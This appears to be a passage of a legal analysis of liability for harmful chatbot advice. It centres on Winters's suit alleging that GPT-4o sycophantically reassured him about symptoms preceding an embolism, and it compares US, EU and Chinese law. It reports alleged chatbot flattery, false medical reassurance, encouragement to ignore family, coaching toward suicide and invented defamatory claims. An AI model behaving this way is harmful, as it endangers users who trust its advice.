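Under strict product liability, the plaintiff has to show that a defective product caused the injury, however careful its maker was. A negligence claim depends on the maker's conduct. The table lists Winters's claims as Tech Justice Law pleaded them.

| Claim | What he has to prove | What he relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or its design did more harm than good | Sycophancy, memory of past chats, a humanlike manner, and no automatic stop in a medical crisis |
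| Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI knew or could have known of the risk, and the lack of an adequate warning contributed to the injury | A label telling users that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" |
| Negligence, in design and in warnings (two claims) | OpenAI owed him reasonable care, failed to take it, and so injured him | Safety testing cut short before the May 2024 release |
| Negligence through breaking a licensing law | OpenAI broke a law meant to protect people like him from this kind of harm, and that caused the injury | A diagnosis and a personal recovery plan |
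| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or misleading practice cost him money or property | Unlicensed advice and claims about safety |
| Negligent undertaking, against Altman | Altman personally took over safety duties and performed them carelessly | An alleged order to finish the testing within days |
| Invasion of privacy | OpenAI seriously intruded on a protected interest | Manipulation of his thinking about his health |

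The design claim has an advantage in California. Under the state supreme court's 1978 decision in Barker v. Lull Engineering, once a plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Winters argues that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI's systems already blocked requests for song lyrics and for instructions on making poison. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a request for lyrics is much easier than recognising that a man who has spent weeks in a recliner shouldn't ignore a tender groin. Better evidence would be that another model from the same months, given the same messages, advised seeing a doctor.

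Research on whether warnings work complicates his claim about them. If users mostly ignore warnings, OpenAI can hardly argue that its label made GPT-4o safe, but Winters will also struggle to show that a bigger label would have persuaded him to go to hospital. He could more easily argue that a warning in the reply about his groin would have changed what he did next.

Strict product liability generally covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial loss. A farmer who lost his sesame crop could in principle sue under it, but someone who overpaid tax on a chatbot's advice would need another claim.

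Parts of the Winters complaint look borrowed from other lawsuits. The paragraph on what an ordinary consumer would expect concerns a chatbot that encourages "delusional and conspiratorial convictions" during a mental health crisis, which wasn't Winters's problem. The complaint also seeks damages under provisions for people who have died. His lawyers can correct these mistakes, but they will eventually have to explain what an ordinary user expects from a chatbot's medical advice. The answer isn't obvious, because many users know that such advice is sometimes wrong.

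### Practising medicine without a licence

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for Nelson's parents, said in Tech Justice Law's press release that a licensed doctor who had done the same would face severe legal consequences. Both lawsuits try to base a legal claim on this comparison.

Winters relies on two sections of California's Business and Professions Code. Section 2052 bars anyone without a medical certificate from practising medicine. Section 4999.9 prohibits companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms, letters or phrases that imply, in a system's advertising or in how it functions, that a licensed human is providing the care or advice.

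If OpenAI broke either law, California's rules of evidence could create a presumption that it was careless. Winters would still have to show that the violation caused his injury and that the law was meant to prevent this kind of harm and protect people like him. OpenAI could then rebut the presumption by proving that it took reasonable care.

Section 4999.9 took effect on 1 January 2026. This is a serious problem for both suits, because Nelson died in May 2025 and Winters had his embolism that July. California courts presume that a new statute doesn't apply to earlier conduct unless the legislature made clear that it should. The section might still support an order about how OpenAI runs its products now. Of the cases described earlier, only Bowen Wan's includes events after the section took effect, since GPT-4o helped her stop her medicine in January and February 2026.

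The statute's wording is also a problem for Winters's claim. His lawyers argue that GPT-4o implied it had a licence by assessing his condition with a doctor's authority and confidence. But a confident tone isn't a term or a phrase, and a chatbot can give terrible medical advice without suggesting that a licensed human wrote it. A reply beginning "As your cardiologist" would fit the statute far better than anything his lawyers quote.

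Section 2052 was in force throughout, so it is the better basis for this claim. No reported ruling appears to have settled whether a company practises medicine under it when the company's program answers a user's question. The publisher of a medical encyclopaedia doesn't practise medicine, even when a reader uses the book to diagnose himself. GPT-4o went further by interpreting Winters's own test results and writing him a treatment plan.

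Even then, the missing licence may not have caused the harm. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), New York's highest court held that a patient could not prove negligence just by showing that the chiropractor who treated her had no medical licence, because a licence would not have made the treatment safer. New York later changed the rule by statute. California's presumption may help Winters avoid that result, but OpenAI will probably make the same argument about causation.

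### The terms of use

OpenAI can point out that it warned users, in the terms in force when Winters fell ill, not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Those terms also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months. Winters had bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription, at $20 a month, only in June 2025, so his cap would have been $100. The terms also required private arbitration for most disputes with American users unless the user opted out within 30 days.

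These terms may protect the company less against an injured person than they appear to. In Vandermark v. Ford (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car maker and its dealer could not use a contract to escape strict liability for injuries from a defective car. If a chatbot is a product, a $100 cap should not limit strict liability for the injuries it causes either. The cap is a bigger obstacle for someone who has lost only money, because courts give companies more freedom to limit that kind of liability. Arbitration depends on agreement, and Nelson's parents, who are suing partly for their own loss, can argue that their son's acceptance of the terms didn't bind them.

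The complaint also describes a change in OpenAI's usage policy, which is separate from its terms. Winters's lawyers say the policy used to forbid people from using ChatGPT to give others medical advice, and that a revision of 29 October 2025 forbade people from getting personalised medical advice from it without a licensed professional's involvement. That reading may be too broad, since the revised policy refers to the "provision" of such advice and could still be aimed mainly at people who advise others. Either way, Winters was injured three months before the revision, so he can't have broken the new rule.

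Ten weeks after that revision, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which invites users to connect their medical records. The company had said in August 2024 that models like GPT-4o "can widen access to health-related information", and it has since called better health one of the defining benefits it expects from AI. Encouraging people to ask about health is consistent with telling them to see a doctor. But because OpenAI invited the questions, it would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen people acting on the answers.

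#### What Walters decided about disclaimers

The clearest American ruling on a general assistant's disclaimers comes from a defamation case. In 2023 Fred Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money, though Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

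OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Riehl knew the story was false and that its terms warned users about invented facts, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reported. The judge let the case go on, but in May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he gave it, he had seen its general warnings, and he soon established that the accusation was untrue. She also found no proof that OpenAI had been at fault and no damages that Walters could recover.

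Model makers will cite the Walters ruling whenever a user complains of a wrong answer, but its reasoning about disclaimers applies poorly to medical advice. Nobody believed the story about Walters, whereas Winters says he believed GPT-4o and stayed in his recliner because of it. His hospital doctors' notes from the time support his account. Riehl could also disprove the answer he got using documents he already had, but Winters would have needed a scan.

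The part about fault may prove more useful to OpenAI. Walters had argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements. The judge replied that on this view nobody could operate a language model, however much care they took to reduce errors and warn about them. A plaintiff who claims negligence over bad advice must therefore identify a specific precaution that the company failed to take. A plaintiff could point to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released without a release test for sycophancy and despite its own testers' doubts. Winters would still have to connect that failure with the replies he received after OpenAI had reversed the update.

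### The user's choices and other causes

OpenAI can also argue that Winters should have checked what he was told. In California, a jury can reduce the award by the user's share of the fault, even in a strict liability case, but the user's carelessness doesn't automatically defeat the claim.

According to the complaint, Winters repeatedly asked GPT-4o between January and July 2025 whether it was certain he didn't need professional help. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor way to check its advice, but many people wouldn't know that, and a company that observes how its product is used should expect users to do it. His ignoring pleas from his family and church gives OpenAI a better argument, though GPT-4o allegedly encouraged him to dismiss them.

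OpenAI has already argued in a different kind of case that the harm had other causes. Adam Raine was a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. In November 2025 OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported several years of suicidal thoughts before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). As in Winters's case, the number of referrals matters less than which messages they followed.

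Under California law, the advice has to be a substantial factor in causing an injury, though it doesn't have to be the only cause. This test is awkward to apply to false reassurance, which does harm by delaying treatment. A patient who sues over a delayed diagnosis has to show that earlier treatment would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose a doctor who saw Winters in June would have had a 60 percent chance of preventing the embolism. Winters could recover damages for all of it, less his own share of the fault. If the chance was 40 percent, he would recover nothing for the embolism, even though the advice had taken away a real chance of avoiding it. Some American states award part of the damages in such cases, but California's courts have refused to.

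### Whether a chatbot is a product

The strict liability claims fail if a chatbot's advice isn't a product. American courts faced much the same question decades ago with books and charts.

In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, became critically ill from eating them, and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. In 1991 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The judges worried that people would stop publishing useful knowledge if they had to pay whenever it was wrong.

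The same court had ruled differently on aeronautical charts. Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981) arose from a crash near Las Vegas. The pilots' chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. The court treated the chart as a defective product. In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), the court held the chart maker liable for a chart based on a faulty procedure, even though the government had designed the procedure, because the company had turned the government's text into its own product.

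The judges in the mushroom case explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

| | Mushroom guide | Approach chart | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people use it | They read it and apply it to what they find | They follow it directly | Either, depending on the question |
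| What it contains | Descriptions and advice | Technical data in graphic form | Mostly prose, sometimes a figure or a schedule |
| Who it is for | Every reader gets the same text | Every pilot gets the same chart | The answer depends on what the user has typed |
| Is the content a product? | No | Yes | No appeals court has decided |

A chatbot's answers can resemble either a chart or a book. When a grower asks how much weedkiller to mix into ten litres of water, he uses the number much as a pilot uses a chart. Months of conversation about an illness are closer to a book, or to a talk with a doctor. The chart cases would also help a plaintiff if the chatbot had taken a wrong figure from a web page, because the chart maker couldn't avoid liability by blaming the government for the error.

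The mushroom case helps OpenAI less than it first appears to, because the publisher had neither written nor edited the book and the court didn't decide whether the authors would have been liable. OpenAI trained the system that wrote Winters's answers, so its position is closer to an author's than to that of a publisher who bought finished copies.

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app, and she sued the app's company and Google. On 21 May 2025, in the most important American ruling on chatbots as products, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of the case go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

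Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", a phrase that Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes from the order. A character that passes itself off as a real person might be a design defect, but what the character wrote would count as expression.

This distinction probably explains why Winters's lawyers wrote so much about memory, flattery and GPT-4o's humanlike manner. A design that makes a model agree with a frightened user looks like a defect, whereas the statement that his groin was nothing to worry about looks like an idea. The distinction also means that the most obvious errors may support the weakest product claims. The sesame farmer, for example, complains only that the content of his spraying plan was wrong, so someone in his position would have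 to rely on the chart cases or on negligence.

Plaintiffs who choose the design argument will need evidence that the feature produced the advice. For example, experts could run GPT-4o on Winters's messages with and without its stored memories. If its answers dismissed the groin pain equally often in both conditions, memory would not explain the error.

Conway also allowed Garcia to pursue her claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied the computing services it needed. Conway found that these allegations, if true, were enough to show that Google had substantially taken part in building the product. A company whose model runs inside another company's chatbot could face the same argument, though merely supplying a general-purpose model might not be enough.

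The case settled before anyone tested the allegations. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open, which is fair, because a ruling on a motion to dismiss isn't a finding that a product was defective. A federal trial judge in Florida also can't bind the California court hearing Winters's case. In 2023 a California judge handling the social media addiction lawsuits held that the platforms were not products, though she let the negligence claims go ahead. Both plaintiffs' teams have also claimed negligence, and those claims could survive a similar ruling.

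Treating chatbots as products would also give a ChatGPT user with a strict liability claim less to prove than a patient whose doctor gives bad advice, since the patient has to prove carelessness. One justification for this odd result is that nobody can ask a chatbot to explain its reasoning in court, and the company holds most of the evidence about how the chatbot was tested. OpenAI can answer that its service is more like a consultation than a car, and that the law has good reasons for requiring proof of fault when people give advice.

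#### Fault and loss in the Hangzhou case

The Hangzhou Internet Court accepted much the same argument in the case of Liang, whom a chatbot had promised 100,000 yuan over an invented university campus. Besides finding that the promise didn't bind the company, the court held that the chatbot was a service, not a product. The classification mattered because Chinese law makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault.

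The judges required fault because they thought a chatbot's answers don't usually carry the kind of danger that justifies strict liability, its provider can't fully predict or control them, and strict liability might hold back the industry. They said the provider had to block unlawful content, warn users clearly that answers might be wrong, and take reasonable technical steps to make them more accurate. The company had displayed warnings and used retrieval to improve its answers, so the judges found it wasn't at fault.

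Liang also had no real loss to claim for, and he couldn't show that the invented campus had changed any decision he made. The farmer in Anhui would have a much stronger case on both points, with 150 mu of dead sesame and a chat log of the advice that led to it. He would still have to identify a reasonable precaution that the company had neglected, such as checking whether a recommended herbicide's label lists the crop. The judges' view that chatbot answers aren't especially dangerous is also more convincing for a question about a campus than for one about a drug or a pesticide.

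### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and that includes making someone pay damages for it. Character Technologies argued that Garcia's entire case was an attack on speech that its users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it couldn't serve. But she wasn't prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had relied on analogies without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model.)

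In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-expression group FIRE urged the judge to let an appeals court decide the point early. The case later settled, which ended the chance of an appeal.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has published sharp criticism of Conway's ruling. It argues that the Supreme Court has protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, and that chatbots do the same. Conway's one-sentence objection seems too quick, because people read a chatbot's answers for what they mean, and a law banning chatbots from criticising the president would plainly raise a free-speech problem.

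A user given a wrong dose may still be able to sue. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that the First Amendment would defeat most injury claims, including negligence, unless the output met the demanding test for incitement to violence. But patients have long sued doctors over words alone, and the Supreme Court acknowledged in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) that malpractice law can regulate what professionals tell their clients. A court could therefore treat chatbot output as speech and still allow a claim over careless personal advice. Plaintiffs would have difficulty because malpractice depends on a professional relationship, and the mushroom case suggests that an author who addresses the public at large has more freedom to be wrong. However, a chatbot that has read a user's lab results is advising that user individually.

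In October 2026, a widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that OpenAI couldn't use the First Amendment as a defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Any ruling may not settle whether the defence applies to medical advice, since she didn't rely on ChatGPT's advice herself.

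### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a stranger recommends a dangerous dose on a forum, an injured reader can sue the stranger but usually not the forum. The protection doesn't cover a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

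That exception is the main problem for a model maker. GPT-4o composed the replies to Winters, and no outside author had written that his recliner was "buying" his future. In *Defamation by chatbot* (Daily Journal), a lawyer expects companies to argue that a model only remixes text from its training data, but says immunity should fail when the false statement didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said that the section's protection "almost certainly" doesn't extend to AI-generated content.

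A company's case for immunity is strongest when its chatbot finds a web page and repeats it accurately. If the sesame plan had come word for word from a farming site, an American company could argue that the site had provided the information. But a chatbot that combined a page about soybeans with the farmer's question about sesame would have created something new. This gives companies some reason to quote and link to their sources, which could also help users check them.

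*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shows that the existing rulings decide little. It covers cases about related uses of AI and algorithms.

| Case | What the company used | Result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan v. X (2024) | Generative AI to moderate users' posts | Protected |
| Forrest v. Meta (2024) and Bouck v. Meta (2026) | AI tools that improve or revise advertisements | Possibly unprotected, depending on the facts |
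| Anderson v. TikTok (2024) | An algorithm that recommended a dangerous video to a child | Not protected |

None of these companies had answered a user's question. Crowell & Moring warns that a chatbot that draws on data to give advice may not be protected, and treats the issue as undecided by the courts. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, argue for wider immunity, reasoning that an AI advertising tool works the same way whatever the advertiser wants from it. That argument is reasonable when a fraudster asks for a convincing advertisement, but much weaker when a user asks in good faith and the mistake comes from the chatbot.

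### The loss of useful advice

The defence with the widest appeal is that liability would take useful help away from millions of people. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, his commentary on Garcia, law professor Eric Goldman warned that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he also said such suits might ultimately fail. OpenAI's spokesman has made a milder version of the argument about Winters.

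How convincing it is depends on what the court is asked to do. Winters wants damages and an order making ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment. He also asks the court to suspend OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe, and Nelson's parents have made a similar demand. If ChatGPT had refused all questions about diagnosis, it could not have warned the family in Indonesia about a possible stroke. Damages would leave OpenAI free to keep answering and to decide which safeguards are worth their cost, though very large awards might still push it towards refusing.

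ChatGPT's benefits also count for less in a design case than in a public debate. A jury would be asked to compare GPT-4o with a feasible, safer version, not with a world without chatbots. Much of the general good that ChatGPT does would be present in both versions, so OpenAI would have to explain what users gained from a model that agreed with them too readily.

### Cases still under way

In California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered on 3 February 2026 that 12 lawsuits against OpenAI proceed together. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order decided only how to organise the litigation, but a ruling in those cases on whether ChatGPT is a product would matter a great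 deal to Winters and to Nelson's parents, who sued later in the same state's courts.

In April, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, declined to pause a wrongful-death case, Lyons v. OpenAI, while the state cases went ahead. He reasoned, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which specific risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. By the same logic, Winters will need evidence about medical errors in particular, because evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could worsen a delusion wouldn't prove that it knew GPT-4o would tell people to ignore a blood clot.

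In September, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to apply to Winters's case, because he was the person in danger and had described his symptoms to ChatGPT.

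Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, and dangerous medical advice is among their allegations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. State consumer-protection laws often let an attorney general seek penalties for misleading claims without proving that the claims injured a particular person, so these suits could avoid the medical arguments over causation that Winters faces. But because the states filed separately, the eight courts may reach different conclusions.

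## Who bears the loss, and what new laws change

Of the people described here who lost something by following a chatbot's advice, only Jake Moffatt is known to have won compensation. He was awarded $812. The accountability gap is easiest to measure by comparing cases where different sources give the same advice. Suppose a patient with severe epilepsy asks whether she can stop taking a medicine that is working, and is told she can. She stops, has a seizure and breaks her hip. The advice could have come from her neurologist, a chatbot on a clinic's website or a general-purpose AI assistant.

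| | Neurologist | Clinic's own chatbot | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty owed | The skill and care of a competent specialist | Probably reasonable care, because she is the clinic's customer | Unsettled for the advice itself |
| What she must prove | The advice fell below the professional standard and caused the injury | The clinic was careless, she reasonably relied on the answer, and it caused the injury | A defective design or a specific careless act, and that it caused the injury |
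| Insurance | Malpractice cover, which many places require | The clinic's policy, unless it excludes AI | Whatever cover or money the model maker has |
| Complaints body | A medical licensing board | The clinic's regulator, if it has one | None that handles medical advice |
| Usual outcome | A settlement if the claim is strong, but most injured patients never make one | Few cases so far; the businesses lost the two leading ones | No known award for wrong medical advice |

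The first column shows what the law offers, but few patients get it. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. So the patient could easily get nothing from the neurologist either. She could still complain to the medical board without hiring a lawyer, and the board could stop the neurologist from giving other patients the same advice.

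The gap is probably wider for financial advice in Britain, because a regulated adviser's client can complain to an ombudsman for free and a ChatGPT user can't.

### Insurance exclusions

A claimant who wins an award may recover little if the defendant can't pay it, and insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for general liability policies that took effect in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for harms such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted wording for professional and directors' policies that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI.

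Each insurer decides whether to add these exclusions, so the forms don't show how many businesses have lost cover. The risk of going uncompensated is greatest for someone injured by a small deployer's chatbot. An airline can easily pay $812, but an uninsured clinic might go bankrupt before it paid for an injured patient's years of care.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The largest change in the law comes on 9 December 2026, when EU countries must start applying the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. Both sets of rules make manufacturers strictly liable. The new directive adds that software is a product, whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet, and that companies developing AI systems count as manufacturers. It also covers products that a business supplies free of charge, so people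 using the free version of a chatbot could claim too.

The injured person still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Suppose the patient with epilepsy lives in Germany and gets her answer in 2027 from a newly launched general assistant.

1. She gives the court her chat log and medical records. If they make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of medical answers.
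2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
3. If the company complies but the case is still too technically difficult for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works.
4. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

This could help her a lot, because national courts often require a high degree of probability. The Directive also weakens two defences that OpenAI can try against Winters in California. Under the Directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a contract can't limit what the company owes an injured person, so a $100 cap would have no effect.

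The company would keep other defences. It isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue about wrong answers because chatbots are known to give them. The court can reduce or refuse compensation if the patient was at fault, perhaps for ignoring her doctor's clear instructions. She can't prove a defect just by showing that a newer model gives better answers.

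#### Whether wrong advice is a defect

None of this helps the patient unless bad advice can make a chatbot defective. Her claim may fail because the Directive's introductory text states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", and gives the contents of media files and e-books as examples.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had already dealt with bad advice in print in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), which concerned a health column in an Austrian newspaper. The columnist, a member of a religious order and an expert in herbal medicine, recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The printed time for leaving it on the skin was two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

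The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. It treated the advice as a service that the newspaper merely carried, and the mistake as unrelated to the newspaper's own characteristics or use. The reader could still sue under national law, for instance by proving fault.

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, applied this ruling to chatbots in his written advice to the German parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). He concluded that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice would not create product liability, even if it damaged someone's health. He conceded that the court's distinction between products and services is weaker now that the new Directive covers some services, but he considered the sentence about information decisive. The German government's official reasons for its new law, published by the Bundestag, also exclude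 information.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) takes a broader view of the Directive's scope. The institute, which develops proposals for law reform, would ask whether a company gives consumers software as a tool or uses software to provide them with a service. It thinks a companion chatbot would clearly be a product under that test. Wagner could accept this and still reject the patient's claim, since a chatbot can be a product without every wrong answer being a defect. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* is harder to reconcile with his view, because it gives a chatbot that induces a user to self-harm as an example of what the rules cover.

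The patient's best argument is that software would have made the mistake that harmed her, whereas a person made the horseradish mistake in the newspaper. Under the Directive, software can cause damage "through its execution". The company could reply that its software ran as designed and that she came to harm only because she believed the words, as the newspaper's reader did.

She would have a better chance if she could show a pattern. One wrong answer looks much like a misprint, but evidence that the chatbot regularly encourages people to stop vital medicines would look more like a fault in the software. The company's own tests might contain that evidence. Causation is another obstacle. Nearly all harm from chatbot advice happens because a person acts on it, and the European Law Institute points out that causation is harder to establish when a program's output only prompted someone to make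 a harmful decision.

#### Losses the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes purely financial loss and property that the owner uses only for work. The table applies these limits to some of the losses described earlier, leaving aside whether the advice was a defect.

| Loss | Is this kind of loss covered? |
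|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | Yes, as personal injury |
| Winters's blood clots | Yes, as personal injury |
| Rosenthal's mental health crisis | Yes, if doctors certify a recognised condition |
| The sesame crop | No, if the farmer grew all of it to sell |
| Tax on an overfilled ISA | No, because it is purely financial |
| Moffatt's full-price ticket | No, because it is purely financial |

Wagner calls the effect of the rule on work property absurd. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can claim for the damage but the owner of a delivery van can't. He would like Germany to cover work property too, but doubts it can, because the Directive bars countries from offering more protection than it does.

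#### Which chatbots and which countries

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* uses the original wording, under which the rules applied to products from after 9 December. A correction has since made the start date one day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

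The Directive's start date is hard to apply to chatbots. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, but OpenAI keeps replacing the model inside it. Under the Directive, an update creates a new product only if it is a "substantial modification". Unless product-safety rules set a different test, that means a change that the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee and that creates or increases a hazard. A company could argue that its latest model is an ordinary improvement, which would leave its users under the 1985 rules, where software isn't mentioned. A chatbot launched as a separate product would more clearly count as new.

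Not every country will be ready. In late summer, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states had finished, 12 had draft laws, seven were taking first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's draft had not reached parliament when Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) last covered it, and Bulgaria's had not by 27 November. Bulgaria plans to apply its law retroactively.

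If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the Directive in a claim against a private company. Judges must interpret the country's existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Countries' finished laws may also differ. Finland and Sweden have drafted laws with a lower threshold for presuming a defect, and Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this.

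### Who would pay for the sesame

Wu, the farmer in Anhui, would have trouble recovering his 150,000 yuan under any of three legal systems, though for different reasons.

In China, after the Hangzhou ruling, Wu would probably have to prove that the company had been careless, which would be harder than proving the advice or the loss. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, writes that Chinese providers with filters, conspicuous warnings and safeguards such as retrieval have so far defended claims successfully. Wu could argue that a warning he overlooked for more than a year wasn't conspicuous. Liang also expects courts to demand more of companies that have more control over the service and profit more from it, which might help him.

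Wu's own conduct would count against him, and a court could reduce any award, because China's pesticide regulations require users to keep to the crops on the label. The same regulations require sellers to explain what a pesticide is for. If Wu's seller didn't, he may have a better claim against the seller than against the chatbot company, because the regulations already set out the seller's duty.

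Suppose Wu farms in Germany and uses a chatbot launched after the Directive takes effect. His claim would fail because he used the crop only for work, and on Wagner's reading it would also fail because the spraying plan is information. The first problem might not arise if he kept part of the crop for his family, since the Directive covers property used for both work and private purposes. The second might not arise if an AI agent controlled the drone's sprayer directly, because the software would then have caused the damage without anyone acting on its advice.

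Otherwise he would have to rely on German fault law, which has a precedent that favours farmers. In 1968, after a contaminated vaccine killed a poultry farm's chickens, Germany's highest civil court required the manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault. Wagner credits that decision with founding the country's product liability law. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a chatbot's spraying plan like a vaccine.

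In the United States, federal law prohibits using a pesticide in a way inconsistent with its label. If the herbicide's label didn't list sesame, the farmer would have broken the law by spraying the crop with it, and so would any drone operator he hired to do so. The herbicide's manufacturer would have a good defence. In Bates v. Dow Agrosciences (2005), the Supreme Court held that federal pesticide law didn't block several claims by Texas peanut farmers whose crops a herbicide had damaged, but the label in that case had recommended the product for peanuts.

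The farmer could still sue the model maker, perhaps by comparing the plan to a faulty aeronautical chart. But his failure to follow the label could defeat the claim even if the chatbot's plan was plainly wrong, because in Texas a claimant who is more than 50 percent responsible for the harm recovers nothing.

### Abandoned and pending laws

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that the Product Liability Directive wouldn't reach. It would have helped people suing for fault under national law. Its two main tools, according to Wagner, were access to evidence and presumptions about causation. The proposal was withdrawn in early 2025, according to Wolf Theiss. If Wagner is right about KRONE, people harmed by wrong advice are among those who lose most from the withdrawal, because they will have to prove fault without either tool. He nevertheless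 thinks abandoning the proposal was correct.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court and would treat AI systems as products, settling a question that Judge Conway could answer only for one case. The European Law Institute listed the bill as pending in June 2026. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

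Some states have focused on advice that normally requires a licence. New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced in 2025, would make a company liable if its chatbot gave a substantive answer that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, in fields such as medicine and law. Telling users they were talking to a machine would not be a defence. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law by the end of December, when the legislature's two-year term ends. Illinois has gone further on therapy, banning companies since August 2025 from offering it through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. California's section 4999.9 prohibits only implying that a licensed human is involved.

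State officials are also using existing laws. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October followed Florida's, who sued in June, Bernard and Hendrix reported. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and that OpenAI presented it as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI has pointed to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states on policy. The October suits are less than two months old, so courts probably won't decide for months whether they can proceed.

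A state victory wouldn't necessarily compensate victims, because penalties normally go to the state. But a settlement could include money for them, and the suits might uncover internal documents that people such as Winters could use in their own cases.

### Whether companies should pay more often

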